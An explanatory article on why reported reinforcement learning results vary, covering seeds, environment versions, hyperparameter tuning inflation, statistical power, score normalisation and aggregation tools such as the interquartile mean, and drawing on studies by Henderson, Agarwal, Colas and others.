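# Reproducibility of reinforcement learning experiments: how hyperparameter tuning, experiment managers and benchmark harnesses affect reported results

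## How a reinforcement learning result is produced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, control simulated and real robots, and solve mathematics problems in words. A paper that proposes a new method usually supports it with a table of scores in which the new method has a higher average than older ones.

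A reinforcement learning score depends on the algorithm and on the software around it: the library that implements the algorithm, the program that launches the training, the search for good settings, and the benchmark that scores the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, an early study of the problem, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) divided the causes of unstable results into extrinsic factors, such as settings and codebases, and intrinsic factors, such as random seeds and the properties of the task.

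### One small example

In the toy task CartPole, a learner, called the agent, must keep a pole from falling off balance on a cart that slides along a track. The simulated cart, pole and track are the environment. At every step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), pushes the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1. According to *Cart Pole*, a reference page by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the task, an attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves the central stretch of the track, or the attempt reaches a step limit. Each attempt is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. An agent that keeps the pole up for 130 steps and then drops it has a return of about 130.

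The policy is the rule that maps the four numbers to a push. In most current work it is a neural network that starts with random weights, which the algorithm adjusts during training. Settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the learning rate or the size of the network, are called hyperparameters, and a complete set of values for them is a configuration. The seed is the number that initializes the program's random number generator. In CartPole it determines the network's initial weights, the slight random tilt and drift at the start of each episode, and any randomness in the agent's pushes. Training the agent once with one configuration and one seed is called a run.

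*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to experimental method, compares an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each trained agent to a single rat. One agent's performance is weak evidence for a claim about the algorithm, just as one rat's run through a maze is weak evidence for a claim about its subspecies.

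### Why small differences can grow

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by acting, whereas a program that learns to classify photographs uses a collection that existed before training began. Patterson and colleagues point out that the quality of the agent's data depends on what the agent has already learned.

In two CartPole runs that differ only in their seeds, the first network may mostly push the cart left, so the pole tends to fall right, while the second does the opposite. Each algorithm then corrects for the falls in its own data, and the resulting policies, which differ in new ways, collect the next batch. Patterson and colleagues trace the variation between agents to the random starting point and the data each agent encounters afterwards.

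*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a closed loop and identifies a second way that differences between runs can grow. Many algorithms update their estimates of future reward from their own earlier estimates, so an early error can feed later ones. As a result, a policy may improve, collapse and recover within a single run. Differences do not always grow, however. On an easy task, two runs that differ during training may still both end at the maximum return.

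### The algorithms and test suites that recur

Six algorithms account for much of the evidence on reproducibility.

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the future reward of each available action, then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly from fresh experience, which it then discards, and limits how far each update can move the policy.
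- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as motor forces: one network outputs an action and another estimates its value.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also pairs a policy with a value estimate and learns from a large store of past experience, with a bonus for keeping actions varied.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is common for language models. The model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average.
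- Behaviour cloning ignores reward and trains a network to copy the actions in a dataset.

The test suites fall into three families. Atari and MuJoCo let the agent act while it learns. Atari consists of games for the Atari 2600 console, run in an emulator. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent learns to move jointed bodies such as the one-legged Hopper.

D4RL and Minari provide datasets for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset rather than from data it collects itself. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) paired datasets from human demonstrators, hand-written controllers and partly trained agents with simulators for scoring the resulting agent. Minari is its maintained successor, but Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) warn in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that Minari's datasets are not bit-identical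 to the D4RL originals, so some scores may differ from older reports for that reason alone.

Researchers usually test language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on sets of mathematics problems. A program checks each final answer, and the score is the share of problems solved.

### From a configuration file to a results table

Henderson and colleagues report a score of 2790 ± 62 for PPO on Hopper, and many decisions went into producing that number.

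The first step was the configuration, which specified a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units, 2 million training steps, and default values for most other settings. When Henderson and colleagues changed only the policy network, to layers of 400 and 300 units, the entry fell to 61 ± 33. They varied one setting at a time, and they note that a larger network may need a different learning rate or update limit, so the drop does not show that large networks perform worse in general.

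The library came next, in this case OpenAI Baselines. Two libraries' implementations of PPO can differ in details that papers don't mention, and Henderson and colleagues found that such details can change scores dramatically.

The environment has versions too. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents the library that succeeded OpenAI Gym as the standard interface to these tasks. By convention, a task's version number goes up whenever its behaviour changes. CartPole's step limit is 200 in version 0 and 500 in version 1, so a flawless policy's score depends on which version the configuration file names. Other changes are harder to notice. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists a "healthy" reward that earlier versions gave at every step, even when the robot was in an unhealthy state, and a pair of feet with unequal friction. Behaviour can differ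 even under the same version number, because the underlying simulator, MuJoCo, has its own releases. According to Farama Foundation documentation, its exact behaviour shifts slightly between them as the order of floating-point operations changes.

Wrappers are small layers of code around the environment that alter the observations, actions or rewards without changing the task itself. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains that most Gymnasium tasks come with several, including one that enforces the step limit. This limit can affect learning as well as the maximum score. When the pole falls, no further reward is possible, so the algorithm should value what follows at zero. When time runs out with the pole still up, more reward would have come, so the algorithm should use its estimate of that future reward. Towers and colleagues note that the older OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the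 two cases. Code that treats running out of time as a failure trains the agent to expect no further reward in either case.

The experiment manager then starts the configured runs, records their returns, saves their state at intervals and resumes any that stop. Someone has to decide how many seeds to run, and whether to resume a crashed run or leave it out of the average. A resumed run continues exactly as it would have without the interruption only if the manager restores the network weights, the stored experience, and the states of the environment and the random number generator.

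Henderson and colleagues kept mostly to default settings, but many studies add a hyperparameter tuner. The tuner proposes configurations, passes them to the experiment manager for training, and uses the scores to propose more until the budget runs out. The reported score then depends on the ranges searched, the number of configurations tried, the number of runs for each, and whether the older methods in the table were tuned in the same way. Patterson and colleagues recommend first selecting a configuration, checking that the best values do not lie at the edge of the range, and then running a separate experiment with that configuration.

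Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, read the source code and documentation of 18 open-source systems and sorted what they found into 28 kinds of component. Three of these directly concern how experiments are run and compared.

| Component | Systems that have it (of 18) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment manager | 10 | Stable Baselines3, RLlib, Acme, Dopamine and six others |
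| Hyperparameter tuner | 3 | RL Baselines3 Zoo, RLlib, MARLlib |
| Benchmark manager (runs rival algorithms under one shared set-up) | 1 | BenchMARL |

Nine of the 18 frameworks that Liu and David sampled are environments, such as Gymnasium, which supply tasks and mostly leave training to other software. The other nine are training frameworks, and all of them have an experiment manager, but only three have a tuner. Among the environments, only Unity ML-Agents has an experiment manager. Users of a framework that lacks a component may still do that step with their own script or an outside library. Omi and colleagues, for instance, combined the algorithm library d3rlpy with the tuner Ray Tune. The count suggests that tuning and comparison often happen in code that each team assembles for itself, but Liu and David did not measure any effect on scores.

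Training produces a long sequence of policies, and a paper's results table reports the score of one of them, or an average of scores from near the end of training. Echevarrieta and colleagues found three selection rules in common libraries. Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy by default. Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy with the best recent training episodes. Stable Baselines3 can also pause training at intervals, test the current policy on separate validation episodes, and keep the best one.

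To compare the rules, they trained PPO on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each and estimated the true return of every policy produced during training, using 500 fixed starting states. The policy chosen by validation beat the one chosen by either other rule in about 66 percent of comparisons. The advantage was largest where performance had dropped furthest from its peak. A poor rule usually did moderate harm. On a scale from the worst policy in the run to the best, the median choice scored above 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of rule, task and training phase. The comparison favored validation to some extent, because they picked its settings (five episodes per test, with roughly 20 percent overhead) for accuracy on these same tasks. Still, a paper's result measures something different depending on whether it reports the best validated policy or the last one.

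A fixed policy's return varies from episode to episode, so researchers average over several evaluation episodes. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), a study of continuous control, found this variation small compared with the differences between runs, so testing one trained agent for longer is a poor substitute for training more agents. Some papers measure reward throughout learning, while others measure only the performance of the finished policy. Henderson and colleagues averaged the last 100 episodes at the 2-million-step mark, so their figure of 2790 describes performance at the end of training, not at its peak.

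The last step is to aggregate the runs. The entry is a mean over five runs, and the ± 62 is its standard error, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. The standard deviation was therefore about 139, and a reader who mistakes 62 for it will think PPO's results varied less than half as much as they did. Other papers report a median, an interquartile mean or a confidence interval.

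### Putting different tasks on one scale

Hopper returns run into the thousands and CartPole's stop at 500, so a plain average over tasks would mostly reflect the task with the largest numbers. The usual remedy is the normalised score:

normalised score = (return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

On a normalized scale, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1. Fu and colleagues multiply the score by 100, use a fixed expert for each domain as the reference, and average the random policy's return over 100 episodes. A policy that outperforms the reference scores above 1, or above 100 on their scale.

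Researchers also choose the reference returns used to normalize scores. Minari supplies these only for datasets that came from D4RL, so Omi and colleagues defined the "expert" as whatever policy generated the dataset and used the dataset's average return. Suppose a random policy earns 20 on some task, a true expert earns 3,220, and a new policy earns 1,620. The new policy scores 0.5 relative to the true expert. If its training data came from a half-trained agent that also averaged 1,620, it scores 1.0 under the second definition. Both scores are correct, but the second compares the policy with its training data rather than with expert play.

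### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A second team that wants to check the 2790 could do three different things.

One way to repeat the result is to run the original code with the original configuration. With the original seeds, the numbers should be close but not always identical, because floating-point results vary across hardware. Using new seeds instead tests whether the five original runs were typical.

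Another research group could try to reproduce the result with new code, either by writing PPO from the published description or by taking it from another library. If the new score does not match the original, the description may omit a detail that affects the score, or the new code may contain a mistake.

Reproducibility can also mean that a conclusion holds under changed conditions, such as another task, a newer environment version or a larger tuning budget. With default networks, Henderson and colleagues measured scores of 2790 for PPO and 1632 for DDPG on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the same simulator, PPO scored 2201 and DDPG 4198. Even if all four scores could be repeated exactly, "PPO beats DDPG" would still be false as a general statement.

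The literature has no agreed names for the different ways of repeating an experiment. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes conventions that contradict each other. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) follows the Association for Computing Machinery: "repeatability" means that the original team can get the result again, "reproducibility" means that another team succeeds with the original code and data, and "replicability" covers new code, new data or both. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls a result "robust" if it holds up under reimplementation on the same data.

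Raff and colleagues also sorted 101 papers on these subjects by their main concern. The largest group, about 20 percent, dealt with model selection, or how to decide reliably which of two methods is better. None of the three terms they took from the Association covers this topic.

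## What statistics predicts about seeds and tuning

Some of the trouble with comparing algorithms follows from arithmetic, and a researcher can work it out before training anything. The score of one run is the sum of three parts:

score = μ + s + e

Here μ is the configuration's true mean, the average return over an unlimited number of seeds and test episodes. The training noise s is the amount by which the policy from this particular seed is truly better or worse than μ. The evaluation noise e arises because the researcher tests that policy on a finite number of episodes. Suppose s has a standard deviation of σₛ across seeds, and a fixed policy's return has a standard deviation of σₑ across episodes. The average over n runs, each tested on k episodes, then has a variance of

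σₛ²/n + σₑ²/(nk)

Extra episodes shrink only the second term, while extra runs shrink both. With σₛ = 10 and σₑ = 20, the average over five runs of ten episodes each has a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Testing each of the five policies on 1,000 episodes lowers that only to 4.5, whereas using 20 runs of ten episodes each lowers it to 2.6.

The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on which score the researcher reports. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two small agents, one with memory (an LSTM network) and one without (a plain network, or MLP), to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world that they see only in part. Reveron-Fonseca trained each agent with 30 seeds and replayed every saved policy three more times with fresh randomness. When the score was the share of 64 test maps solved after training, evaluation noise made up 16 percent of the variance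 between LSTM runs and 37 percent between MLP runs.

The second measure was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task, meaning that it solved three quarters of the maps at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 percent of the variation in this verdict, and replaying the same policies changed it for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points would take 11 seeds with the first measure and 93 with the second.

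The choice of maps also adds noise. Testing both agents on the same 64 maps cancels this noise in the comparison between them, but it still affects any claim about new maps. For the MLP's success rate, the choice of maps alone adds an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, which only more maps can reduce, however many seeds are run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher comparing two algorithms can make two kinds of error. A false positive is declaring a difference where none exists, and researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of it. A false negative is missing a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80 percent.

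Suppose each algorithm gets n runs and both sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5 percent level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that bar 80 percent of the time, the true difference Δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.8 in all. Setting Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

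n ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)² runs per algorithm

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per algorithm (15.7 before rounding). Detecting half that difference takes about 63, because halving the difference quadruples the runs needed. The same arithmetic applies to training language models with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on the subject, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99.

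The formula treats the scores as normally distributed and σ as known. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, checked the power of several tests by simulation. Their figures for Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test that lets the two algorithms have different standard deviations, are close to the formula's when the scores are normal:

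| Runs per algorithm | True difference of 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 98% |
| 50 | 69% | over 96% | over 98% |

With five runs, a common number in published work, a researcher would miss a difference of one standard deviation almost three times out of four. Colas and colleagues also ran SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and found SAC ahead by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimated that detecting that gap would take 10 to 15 runs. The formula gives about 18, and the table also suggests that 10 would be too few.

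#### A power analysis in practice

*How Many Random Seeds?*, an earlier tutorial by the same three researchers (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), shows how to plan an experiment this way. It compares two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. A pilot study of five runs each gave means of 3523 and 4905, with standard deviations of 1341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, so the gap of 1382 was not significant. The researchers then calculated that five runs each had a 51 percent chance of missing a true gap of that size, and ten would cut the risk to 19 percent. (They used a one-sided test; the two-sided formula gives about 12 runs instead of ten.) With ten runs each, the means were 3690 and 5323 and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

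The pilot is the weak point in this procedure, because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and on average the estimate is too low. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the correct standard deviation leads to 17 runs, while a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs leads to 7. A noisy pilot may also produce a gap larger than the true one. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the calculation gives.

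They also give an example of a false positive. They compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both using the same DDPG code and settings, and got a p-value of 0.031. A second test also found a significant difference. One such case proves little, because the 5 percent convention allows for it. So they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups and counted how often a test showed a significant difference. With five runs per group, Welch's test did so slightly more often than the nominal 5 percent, and a test based on bootstrap intervals did so about 10 percent of the time.

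The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing runs with replacement, so it works badly when there are too few runs to represent the full range of outcomes. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs and prefer Welch's test with a significance level below 5 percent.

#### Skewed scores and many comparisons

Rare failures make small samples more misleading. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on a navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5 percent of runs end with very low returns. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of including no such failure, in which case the researcher overestimates the average return and underestimates the spread. On this task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

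A correctly calculated confidence interval from a few runs is wide. For three runs, a 95 percent t-interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 2.3 for ten runs. Henderson and colleagues' five-run PPO score on Hopper, 2790 ± 62, has a 95 percent interval of about 172 points either way. Even a t-interval can be too narrow when there are few runs. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes two tasks where the interval was wider after 20 seeds than after three because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

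A paper that compares two algorithms on ten independent tasks, testing each at the 5 percent level, has a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which for ten tests raises the constant in the formula from 16 to about 27.

Training both algorithms on the same seeds and analyzing the difference seed by seed, called pairing, can reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), on simulations of economies, explains that a shared seed can expose both algorithms to the same random events, so subtraction cancels some of the luck. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ. The saving can be very small. Reveron-Fonseca's two agents had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points, which implies 12 unpaired runs per agent to detect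 a 10-point gap, and pairing lowered this only to 11.

### The best of many noisy scores

All of this assumes the researcher fixed the configuration in advance. A researcher who tunes keeps the highest of many noisy scores, which tends to belong to a configuration that was lucky as well as good. This happens because the expected maximum of several random quantities is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values, an inequality given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. The overview discusses this "optimizer's curse" as a flaw in algorithms such as Q-learning, which pick the action with the highest noisy estimate, but the inequality applies equally to a person picking a configuration.

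Take two algorithms that are identical in every respect. None of their hyperparameters has any effect, so every configuration has the same true mean, and the scores of single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. One team tries 5 configurations of its algorithm, and the other tries 50. Each reports its best score. For normally distributed noise, the inflation is as follows:

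| Configurations tried | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Inflation with one seed each | Inflation with five seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points | 10.1 points |
| 500 | 3.04 | 30.4 points | 13.6 points |

The second algorithm appears about 11 points better than the first, although they are the same. The chance of at least one score two standard deviations or more above the mean is about 11 percent in 5 tries and 68 percent in 50. Averaging each configuration over five seeds divides the noise by √5 and cuts the false advantage to about 5 points, but requires five times as many runs.

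Researchers can remove the inflation by picking the configuration with the highest tuning score, rerunning it on fresh seeds, and reporting only the new scores. The noise in the new runs is independent of the choice, so both algorithms' scores average out to the same true mean. Averaging five tuning runs with five new ones would keep half of the inflation. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, a 2023 experimental study, found large drops in scores between tuning seeds and test seeds.

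In practice, hyperparameters do affect performance, which makes a retest less conclusive. Suppose the true means of the configurations vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the noise. The best of 50 single-run scores will lie about 32 points above the average configuration, and the best of 5 about 16 points above it. Half of each margin is real, so a retest on fresh seeds reduces them to about 16 and 8. The second algorithm still leads by 8 points, and anyone who repeats the experiment with those two configurations will find that lead, but it reflects only the larger search. To claim that one algorithm is better than another, a researcher therefore needs a comparable tuning budget for both as well as fresh seeds.

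*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much true return a researcher loses by picking the DQN configuration that looked best in noisy results on a set of small control tasks. With ten or fewer seeds per configuration, tuning separately for each task lost several times as much as choosing one configuration for the whole set, where noise from different tasks partly averages out. The loss approached zero as the number of seeds increased. The paper predicts that published results overstate performance most for algorithms with many hyperparameters, since those have the most configurations to choose from.

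The scoring rule can also introduce selection. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined SUNRISE, a method whose reported Atari scores came from the best of eight configurations, chosen separately for each game, with three runs per configuration. They applied the same rule to its older baseline, DER, using a dummy hyperparameter. If the noise is normal, picking the best of eight three-run averages should add about 0.8 of a single run's standard deviation to each game's score. The inflated DER scores accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

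The published scores for another method, CURL, were the highest of ten evaluations during training. Scored the same way, DER did far better than those figures, and Agarwal and colleagues' own runs strongly favored DER.

Agarwal and colleagues dispute one defense of reporting the maximum, that an engineer may well train ten agents and deploy the best. They answer that training ten and keeping the best is a different algorithm, which uses ten times the compute. To estimate its score, a researcher has to repeat the whole ten-run procedure several times.

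### Summarizing scores across tasks

Most benchmarks contain many tasks, which partly makes up for the shortage of runs. Ten runs on each of 26 games, for example, give 260 scores. Agarwal and colleagues propose three tools for using these scores, all of which start by normalising them.

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 9.5, the mean is 1.63, mostly because of the 9.5. The IQM is the average of the middle four, or 0.55. Real benchmarks have such outliers. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human reference. The median over tasks, the other common summary, is too insensitive to individual scores, since an algorithm could score zero on almost half of the games without lowering it.

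A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the IQM might change with new runs. A program draws N scores with replacement from each task's N runs, then computes the IQM of all the drawn scores together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every threshold τ, the fraction of runs with a normalised score above τ. The curve crosses one half at the median of the pooled scores, and if no score is negative, the area beneath it is the mean. When one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first is better by any reasonable summary, but the curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, IQN and Rainbow, both descendants of DQN, had curves that crossed at a score of about 2, with IQN's higher above that score and lower below it.

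#### What happened to the published Atari results

Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play. Most published results used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five recent methods 100 times on every game, then repeatedly sampled a few of those runs to see what a smaller study might have reported.

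The medians varied so much that some published rankings were doubtful. DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures suggested the reverse. The median also shifts systematically with the number of runs. For a method called SPR, using five runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's mean improvement over DrQ. Between three runs and 100, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 and its IQM by only 0.006. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliable medians need 50 to 100 runs per game. Even with 100 runs, comparing SPR with itself could produce an apparent difference of 20 percent.

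"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also reanalyzed existing runs on the full Atari benchmark, where agents train for 200 million frames. The runs covered 55 games, typically with five runs per game. The confidence intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped substantially, although the M-IQN paper had claimed an improvement in the median score. The intervals for C51 and a DQN trained with a newer optimizer also overlapped substantially, although researchers regarded C51 as much the better algorithm. Some algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean.

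Two methods can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. To compare them, a researcher should compute an interval for the difference, though with few runs it may be too wide to show which method is better. On Atari 100k with five runs, the interval for SPR's median advantage over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18.

#### Where the tools fall short

Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM for a single task. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including lunar landers that flew off into space. The IQM drops the lowest quarter of runs, so it excludes those failures, which a user of the algorithm would want to know about. They consider the IQM most useful across many tasks, where it limits the influence of trivial and near-impossible games. Even there, it may miss an improvement confined to the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, so it is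 sensible to report a performance profile as well.

Unequal tuning is a more basic problem, and bootstrap intervals don't correct for it. Agarwal and colleagues state that their method evaluates performance after the tuning phase. The bootstrap resamples runs of the chosen configuration only, not of the 4 or 49 that were rejected. If the scores come from the tuning runs, the interval surrounds an inflated number. Fresh seeds make the interval sound for that configuration, but the 8-point lead from the larger search remains, and additional runs only make it look more certain. The remedy is to give all algorithms equal tuning budgets and publish what each one received.

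### Can researchers afford it?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a sound benchmark comparison requires more computation than most groups have. They chose eight standard algorithms and 14 small, classic environments, with computing needs low enough to run each algorithm-environment pair about 334,000 times. Treating those runs as the truth, they simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pair, and checked how often the bootstrap intervals from those experiments were right.

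With every environment weighted equally, the 95 percent intervals missed the true value too often when there were fewer than about 100 seeds. At 100 seeds they were still 0.15 wide on a scale where scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. Jordan and colleagues also tried a weighting that prevents any algorithm from ranking first merely because the weights suit it, and this widened the intervals to 0.18. Identifying the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Even the minimum of 100 requires at least 20 times as much computation as papers that use one to five.

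These numbers look far worse than those of Agarwal and colleagues, who found stratified intervals adequate with about ten runs per game. The two teams set different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time, on 26 games, mainly using summaries that resist outliers. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, and they chose the mean so that bad runs would count. A group needs far fewer runs to show one large improvement than to rank eight algorithms.

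Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings and put more effort into what the paper calls scientific testing, which means controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. As an example, they studied exploration methods in a small four-room maze and measured how close each method's value estimates came to the best possible values across the maze. Methods that restart the agent in rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger area. The experiment used 100 runs per method, but such questions can be studied with any compute budget. With only one run, a researcher could freeze the agent partway through training, try each exploration method briefly from that point, and compare the effects.

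Faster simulators shorten runs, which makes it more practical to use many seeds. Jordan and colleagues partly allow for this by exempting groups that have thousands of processor cores and algorithms that finish in minutes. Some newer benchmarks come close to those conditions on ordinary computing budgets. The *CRAX* experiments covered eight environments with 20 seeds each, at 500 million steps per run. Reveron-Fonseca did all 188 runs of the memory study on one laptop processor, at five or six minutes per run in the first part. At that speed, the 11 paired seeds needed for a 10-point gap take about two hours, and the 43 needed for a 5-point gap take about eight.

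The saving doesn't carry over to every benchmark, and fast simulators help most when researchers keep the task small. Agarwal and colleagues put five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games at more than 1,000 GPU-days under the standard protocol, so 63 runs of each would take more than 12,000. They also doubt that more computing power will solve the problem, given how much statistical noise affects results even on 40-year-old video games. Jordan and colleagues expect environments to keep growing more complex, until a group may be able to run an algorithm only once.

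Jordan and colleagues also argue that a benchmark can show which agent is best without showing why, and this remains true even when runs take little compute. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the agent with memory led by 25 points and was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, so the gap was not noise. Memory appears to have helped mainly by letting the agent count steps, which was useful because each episode ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the current step number, its success rate on new maps rose from 65 to 92 percent, against 95 percent for the agent with memory. The controls that uncovered this took 128 further runs, or about one more day on the laptop.

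## Repeating one configuration with new seeds, hardware and schedules

A researcher can measure run-to-run variation directly by training the same algorithm repeatedly with the same settings. The first such experiments varied the random seed. Later ones isolated smaller causes, such as rounding on a graphics processor (GPU) and the timing of parallel workers.

### Henderson and colleagues, one factor at a time

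Much of this work goes back to the 2017 study by Henderson and colleagues. They tested PPO, its forerunner TRPO (trust region policy optimization), DDPG and ACKTR, mostly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They changed one factor at a time from a default configuration and trained five runs for each change, always with the same five seeds.

Replacing PPO's activation function (the formula that shapes each unit's output) in the policy network raised its HalfCheetah score from 2201 ± 323 to 2971 ± 364, but the same replacement in the value network lowered the score to 1288 ± 12. Researchers using DDPG often multiply all rewards by a constant, and a constant below 0.01 could stop the agent from learning. Three libraries' versions of TRPO scored 1939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings.

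DDPG led on HalfCheetah but came last of the four methods on Swimmer, with an average return of 31 against TRPO's 214. A Swimmer robot can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing, so Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to show the learned behavior as well as the return. Many of these averages had wide margins of error because they came from only five runs. For DDPG on HalfCheetah, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3664 to 6574.

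#### Ten identical runs

In the study's best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

This must be a false positive. All ten runs used the same program and configuration, so both groups sample the same distribution and have the same true mean. The variance produced two dissimilar samples from one distribution, not the "statistically different distributions" that Henderson and colleagues said it was enough to create.

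The p-value is also weaker evidence than it seems. Henderson and colleagues averaged the t-test over all of training, and the published t-statistic and p-value could not come from a single test, because with five runs in each group, t = −9.09 implies a p-value of 0.0008 or less. Testing at many points along the curve adds little evidence to a comparison of five seeds against five, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next.

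How the runs were divided also matters. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper does not say how its authors chose one. Sorting ten normally distributed scores and testing the top five against the bottom five gives an average t of about 3.7, which corresponds to p = 0.006. Colas and colleagues found that random splits of identically configured runs rarely differ this much. The TRPO example therefore shows how far apart two five-run averages can be, but not how often that happens.

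Henderson and colleagues criticized papers that report only the best few of their runs. Keeping the best five of ten normally distributed scores raises the average by 0.74 standard deviations.

### Freeing one source of randomness at a time

A seed controls several random processes at once. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated them in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a version of DQN for the Atari game Breakout that gave identical network weights every time they ran it on the same machine, by switching on deterministic GPU arithmetic and giving each random process its own seeded generator. They then varied one source of randomness at a time, training five agents per group for 20 million steps.

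Every 250,000 steps, each agent played 100 test games from 100 fixed starting positions. The agent always took the action it rated highest, so score differences within a group came from the trained networks and not from luck during testing.

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Mean of each run's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
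| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% | 146.7 |
| Rounding on the GPU | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% | 141.9 |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% | 148.6 |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% | 131.2 |
| Choice of stored experience to learn from | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% | 153.4 |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% | 33.6 |

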